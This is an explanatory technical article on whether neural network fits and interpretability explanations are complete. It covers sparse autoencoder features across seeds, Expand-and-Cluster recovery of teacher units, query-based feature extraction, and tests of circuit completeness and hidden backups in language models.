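Paulo and Belrose give the main evidence that each run misses real features. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Features found in more seeds had better descriptions on average, but many features found in only one seed also had descriptions that scored well. For example, one such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 and responded to something else.

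The untrained GPT-2 weakens this evidence. An untrained network still passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find features that track particular tokens and are easy to describe. A good description shows that a feature follows a pattern in the text, but not that the pattern is part of what the network has learned.

Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders with 32,768 hidden units and found that about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had a 42% chance of a match in each other seed, independently across seeds, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have none. Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they reappear, which rules out the simplest version of the missing-features explanation.

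A larger supply of real features could still explain both figures, if some features recur in every run and each autoencoder learns a random sample of the rest from a common pool. To match 42% and 35%, about 38% of the features would have to recur every time, and the pool would have to contain about 290,000 others, nine times the autoencoder's width. A pool that large is not implausible for a language model, since there are many rare names and word fragments. The small effect of removing unstable features is also consistent with this explanation, because a rare but real feature adds little to an average over all tokens.

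If different seeds learn the same space in different coordinates, we need to explain why sparsity does not fix the basis. When each activation is a sum of only a few features, describing it with rotated axes usually takes more active units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* turns this idea into a theorem. Suppose a dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K features, any 2K feature directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and the data cover every combination of K features thoroughly enough. Then any other exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity has the same features, apart from order.

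The toy model breaks this last condition. With eight active features, any 16 directions would have to be independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent. Whether the GPT-2 autoencoders also break it is less clear. With K = 64, the condition concerns sets of 128 directions, and the unstable features effectively occupy 450 to 500 dimensions, enough for 128 independent directions. The features could still fall into many small groups, each crowded into its own plane, but the dimension of the whole set does not show whether they do. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way. Real autoencoders also reconstruct activations only approximately and can stop at local minima, so their features could vary even where the theorem's conditions hold.

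Both explanations can be true of the same autoencoder. In the toy model, each seed covers the plane but fails to find the 20 individual features in it, and the reconstruction error does not reveal this failure. To recover the features from the data, Gerasimov and colleagues took activations for which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the contribution of all the other active features. They then sorted the remainders into 20 clusters, whose centres were much closer to the true features than the autoencoder's own directions were. The method requires the number of features to be specified in advance, and putting the recovered directions back into the autoencoder did not improve its reconstruction.

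## Tests that can show a fit is complete

A loss can rule out a missing component only if it is below a certain threshold, and that threshold is often unknown. More direct tests look for the components themselves, either in the hidden units or in the network's remaining errors. These tests are simplest when the components are already known.

### Looking for known components

If the teacher is available, one can compare its directions with those of the student's hidden units. A teacher component's best overlap is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any hidden unit's incoming weights. It is 1 if some unit's weights are exactly parallel to the component and 0 if every unit's weights are perpendicular to it.

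Another test needs only the outputs. It subtracts the student's output from the target's on each input and measures how strongly the remaining error correlates with each component. In the ten-component example, the correlation is zero for a component that the student fits exactly. For a missing component j, it is 1/j divided by the square root of the loss.

| Component | Seed A: best overlap | Seed A: correlation with error | Seed B: best overlap | Seed B: correlation with error |
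|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 |

Both tests find every gap. The squared correlations for each seed add up to 1, so the missing components account for all of that seed's error. With 10,000 random inputs, the measured correlation for a component that is present would have a standard error of about 0.01, so the gaps would stand out.

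The overlap test can give the wrong result because it measures each unit separately. The twelve-unit student described earlier fits the target exactly, but its best overlap is only 0.87 for both v_1 and v_2. The test can also fail to detect a missing feature. Two units on v_8 with outgoing weights of 1 and −1 give a best overlap of 1 but together contribute nothing, so the outgoing weights of the aligned units should also be summed.

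A badly scaled component can look like a missing one in the error test. If a student has all ten components but its outgoing weights are a sixth too small, its error has a correlation of 0.80 with component 1. Averaging the product of the error and h(v_j·x), then dividing by the component's coefficient, distinguishes the two cases because it gives the fraction of the component that is still absent. This fraction is one sixth for every component of this student and 1 for a missing component.

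Neither test works well when two components are almost parallel. In the earlier example of two ReLU teacher units 10 degrees apart and a single student unit midway between them, the best overlap is 0.996 for both teacher units, and the error has a correlation of only about 0.012 with each (without subtracting the averages). Requiring a different student unit for each teacher unit does reveal that the student has too few units. Sandbrink and colleagues use this kind of matching to score starting weights. For each possible way of pairing student units with teacher units, they multiply each pair's overlap by both units' outgoing weights and add up the results. The score is the largest total.

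However, a single total doesn't show which component is missing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, uses two summary scores. One is the average similarity between hidden units and true features under the best one-to-one matching. The other, uniqueness, is the number of different true features that are the closest match for at least one hidden unit, divided by the number of hidden units. Seeds A and B would both score 0.7 on each measure, although they lack different components. Low uniqueness indicates copies rather than missing components, since a 40-unit student with all ten components would score only 0.25.

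Testing autoencoders on data with known features can reveal failures that reconstruction quality does not show. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data that combine 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three autoencoder designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting. In another setting, every design found only the most frequent features.

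The remaining error can also help when the components are unknown, because a new unit could fit any pattern left in it. *Growing Tiny Networks* (2024) uses linear correlations between a layer's inputs and the desired change in its output to decide which units to add, but warns that these correlations can vanish before the loss reaches its minimum. This would happen with seed A, because the cubic h has no correlation with any linear function of the inputs. The test would find nothing to add even though three components are missing. One could search for the best possible unit instead, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

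### Expand-and-Cluster

Expand-and-Cluster, a method by Martinelli and colleagues, recovers the hidden units of a teacher network from its inputs and outputs alone. By the zero-loss theorem, a wide enough student with exactly zero loss contains all of the teacher's hidden units, along with some extra ones. In practice the loss stays above zero, and the extra units point in different directions in each student. The method therefore trains several wide students and keeps only the directions that recur across them.

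To decide which units are unnecessary, the researchers catalogued what a student with zero or nearly zero loss can contain when its units have biases:

- Duplicate units are the matching units of the zero-loss theorem, with the teacher unit's bias as well as its incoming weights.
- Zero units are the theorem's cancelling units, which now share a bias too.
- Constant units have incoming weights of zero, so they add the same amount for every input. Another constant unit or a bias in the next layer cancels this amount.
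- Linear groups contain units that point in opposite directions, with outgoing weights that add up to zero. With ReLU and similar functions, they produce a linear function of the inputs.
- Linear duplicates reproduce a teacher unit except for a linear error, because some of them point backward. A linear group elsewhere in the layer corrects the error.
- Off-bound units are what Sandbrink and colleagues call out-of-bounds units.

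These types can combine. In one softplus student with 16 units, four units from a linear group and a group of linear duplicates together replaced a single teacher unit.

The method has four steps:

1. Train students of increasing width for a short time, until one width gives a loss near zero.
2. Train several students of that width, from different seeds, to the lowest loss they can reach.
3. Pool the incoming weights of all the students' hidden units and group similar ones. Discard groups that are too small or whose members point in different directions. Replace each remaining group with one unit, using the weights from the student with the lowest loss and adding the outgoing weights of any copies within that student.
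4. Train the resulting small network a little further.

For networks with several hidden layers, the researchers recover one layer, fix it, and train new students for the layers above.

The researchers tested the method on 150 artificial teachers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden units and between 2 and 32 inputs. Many of these teachers have parallel units that divide the input space into a checkerboard, which makes them hard to match. They write that students four times as wide as the teacher reliably reach a loss near zero. At that width, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers to within rounding error. It found the right number of units for 111 of these and up to four too many for the other seven. The failures were mostly teachers with many units per input, whose students were still improving slowly when training stopped.

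Wider students matched their teacher more often, even when the total computation stayed the same. For one teacher with four hidden units, only 2 of 1,024 students of the same width matched it, compared with 72 of 128 students eight times as wide.

The researchers also recovered networks that had learned to classify images. For teachers trained on handwritten digits, five or more students were enough to recover the layer size with at most 10% extra units. Results for other teachers varied more. In the main comparison, the recovered size was within 10% of the true size for ten of the 15 teachers, but it was 92% too large for one ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10.

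A reconstructed layer can have more units than the original and still lack a good match for one of them. One reconstruction of a 64-unit softplus teacher had 9% more units than the teacher, and its outputs differed from the teacher's by a root mean square of only about 0.003. But one teacher unit had a cosine distance of 0.68 from its nearest counterpart, where 0 is a perfect match. This unit accounts for nearly all of the average distance across the 64 units.

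### A component that every seed misses

Expand-and-Cluster can find a component only if students have learned it. If the students from every seed miss the component, no group forms for it, and their agreement may look like evidence that the fit is complete.

The method can also lose a component that only some seeds learn, because it discards small groups. For the artificial teachers with eight hidden units, the researchers trained ten students and required at least eight members per group. Suppose we apply this rule to ten 40-unit students of the ten-component target, and each unit settles on a component independently with the probabilities calculated earlier. About 1.7% of units settle on component 10, so the ten students together have 6.8 such units on average. All ten students would miss the component in only about one trial in 1,000. But in about 63% of trials, its group would have fewer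 than eight members, and the method would discard it. Lowering the minimum to five would reduce this to 19% of trials, but more accidental groups could pass.

The rule counts units rather than students, so eight copies in a single student could pass as a recurring feature. Counting how many students contribute to each group would prevent this.

Using more seeds helps if components are missing by chance, but not if all the students stop training too early. Students tend to learn weak components last, so if every student stops before learning component 10, a hundred students will miss it just as ten did.

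The loss of the reconstructed network is a partial check on whether the fit is complete. For the artificial teachers, the loss fell to rounding error, so a missing component is very unlikely. For the image classifiers it stayed higher, so a weak component could still be missing. The check also detects harmful merging, because merging a pair of units in one of the channels to infinity that Martinelli and colleagues found would raise the loss.

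Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that the number of species seen only once is evidence about how many remain unseen. The same reasoning could apply to components that appear in only one seed. Seeds A and B each have seven components, six of which they share. If seed B has a 6/7 chance of learning any given component, its seven components suggest a total of 7 ÷ (6/7), or about 8.2. The true number is 10. The estimate is too low because both seeds tend to miss the same weak components, so it is safer to treat such estimates as lower bounds.

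Requiring features to recur across seeds can also discard too much. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active units, but almost none were with 256, so the requirement would discard almost every feature in the second case.

### Recovering components by querying the target

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, avoids the problem of shared gaps by not training students at all. The target is a sum

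f(x) = σ_1(v_1·x) + σ_2(v_2·x) + … + σ_n(v_n·x),

in which each component can have its own unknown response function σ_i, and there may be more components than inputs. An algorithm chooses inputs and asks for the value of f at each one.

The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves with different directions and frequencies. A component that varies only along v_i needs only waves along v_i. If we plot each wave as a point, using its direction as the direction from the origin and its frequency as the distance, these waves lie on one line through the origin. A sum of n components therefore gives n lines. The algorithm estimates how much of the function lies in each region of this plot, discards nearly empty regions and divides the others into smaller ones until it has located the lines.

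The guarantee requires the following:

- The slope of every response function stays below some fixed limit.
- Every two directions, treating opposite directions as the same, are at least some minimum angle apart.
- Every answer to a query is accurate to within a small error, which must be smaller for harder problems.
- The reconstruction needs to be accurate only within a chosen distance of the origin.

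Under these conditions, the algorithm finds every direction whose response function differs from a straight line by more than a chosen tolerance within that range. It recovers each direction up to its sign, and every direction it returns is close to a true one. The guarantee holds with any chosen probability below 1. No method can identify linear components individually, because v_1·x + v_2·x is the same function as (v_1 + v_2)·x.

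The limit on slopes excludes the squares and cubes from the earlier examples, whose slopes grow without bound. They must be excluded because the same sum of squares or cubes can be written using different sets of directions. In the Fourier transform, a polynomial is concentrated entirely at the origin, where all the lines meet, so it gives no information about direction.

One could check a student whose response functions meet the conditions by running the algorithm on both the target and the student and comparing the two lists of directions. Copies would not appear in the lists, because the algorithm examines only the function a network computes. The tolerance must be small enough to include the weakest component. A low-loss student cannot replace the target in the queries, because the theorem requires every answer to be accurate and the loss is only an average. Liu proves that the number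 of queries grows polynomially with the size and difficulty of the problem, but it can still be too large for practical use.

### Complete fits and complete explanations

Researchers also call an explanation of a trained network complete when it includes every part of the network that contributes to the behaviour. This differs from a complete fit, which covers the target. For example, a full list of seed A's units and weights would be a complete explanation of a network whose fit is incomplete. An explanation can also leave out important parts of a network that fits its target completely.

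Suppose a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) using three separate parts. An analyst who finds one positive part and stops has an explanation that gives the right output for every input. Comparing outputs will never reveal the other two parts, but removing parts one at a time will. Removing either one of the positive parts makes the output zero, and removing the negative part doubles it. The analyst's explanation wrongly predicts that two of these three removals would change nothing.

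Removing one part at a time fails as a test when another part can take over. In language models, attention heads move information between positions in a text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how backup heads contribute more when researchers remove the heads that normally do a task. This makes it hard to identify a single circuit, the set of parts responsible for the task.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes an attempt to complete a circuit in GPT-2 small that finishes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The paper measures incompleteness by comparing how the circuit and the full model respond to the same removals. Adding eight heads reduced the score from 0.47 to 0.24, so the circuit became more complete but was still missing something.

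### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain which connections the usual search methods miss. They consider a part of the network that receives signals from several others. The part acts as an AND gate if it needs all the signals, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each signal contributes separately.

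Most searches use noising, which means running the model on a normal input and replacing one signal with its value from an altered input, such as a sentence with a different name. Denoising instead runs the model on the altered input and restores one signal to its normal value.

| Gate | Effect of noising one signal | Effect of denoising one signal |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large | None |
| OR | None | Large |
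| ADDER | Partial | Partial |

Noising misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. A step-by-step search with noising may still find one connection of an OR gate, because it leaves earlier signals altered as it continues. Which one it finds depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues can also identify the type of gate by using both methods. They classify connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER.

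They tested the combined method on three language tasks in GPT-2 small, using three existing search techniques. Removing the circuits it found harmed performance more than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between seeds. With one technique and 5,000 connections, pairs of noising-only circuits for the Mary and John task differed by about 510 more connections on average than pairs of combined circuits. In that task, OR gates nearly always received signals from parts with the same function, as one would expect if those parts were backups for each other.

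The classification depends on both methods finding circuits of the same size, because otherwise some ADDER connections look like AND or OR connections. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising-only ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit is mainly theoretical so far.

Both noising and denoising can fail when there are gates in several layers. Suppose the output needs either A_1 and A_2 together, or A_3 and A_4 together. Noising A_1 has no effect because A_3 and A_4 still work. Denoising A_1 has no effect because A_2 is still corrupted. The same is true of the other three signals, so testing them one at a time would find none of the four. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output.

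### Testing for hidden backups

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method that splits a network's weight matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The method searches for the fewest parts that can reproduce the network's outputs on chosen inputs, even when it removes the other parts in the most harmful way. Because it minimizes the number of parts, it can leave out backups.

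To look for such omissions, they remove a part from the full network and, separately, from a bare circuit that contains only the parts they found. If the part has a hidden backup, removing it should harm the bare circuit but hardly affect the full network. They measure harm as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output probabilities from the original, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. They flag a part if removing it raises the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the bare circuit.

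The control was a small network with two attention layers, trained to copy a number. One layer was often switched off at random during training, so each layer learned to do the whole task. The test correctly flagged many parts of these layers. It also flagged some parts of a circuit for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, which suggests this circuit is incomplete. It found no hidden backups in a circuit for two common lines of Python code.

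The test applies only to the small share of parts that meet both conditions, so it can miss partial backups. It would also miss the omission in the example with three sine functions, because removing the part that the analyst found reduces the output to zero in both the full network and the one-part circuit.

Another approach is to remove the whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, did this with four models and found no strong backup circuit in any of them. The paper notes that a backup could still exist if it is spread over many connections or can only be found with different data. With the three sine functions, a second search could find the other positive part, but no search for circuits that reproduce the behaviour would find the negative one.

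### Many explanations that pass the same test

Even an exhaustive search may not leave only one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

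They then interpreted each hidden unit as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. There are so many because a unit's output is a continuous number, so the gate it computes depends on the cutoff above which an output counts as 1. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). With a cutoff of 0.2 it computes OR, with 0.45 it copies the first input, and with 0.8 it computes AND.

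Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also gave more than one answer. The researchers took two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looked for hidden units that behaved like each gate. A match counted only if changing a gate's value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

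When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although they searched only some of the possible circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in parts that have little effect, and a complete list of contributing parts could include several of these circuits. But the list would not show which gate a unit computes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control the network. For anyone who needs a single explanation, they propose stricter tests that account for every part of the network and require evidence that each omitted part has no causal role.
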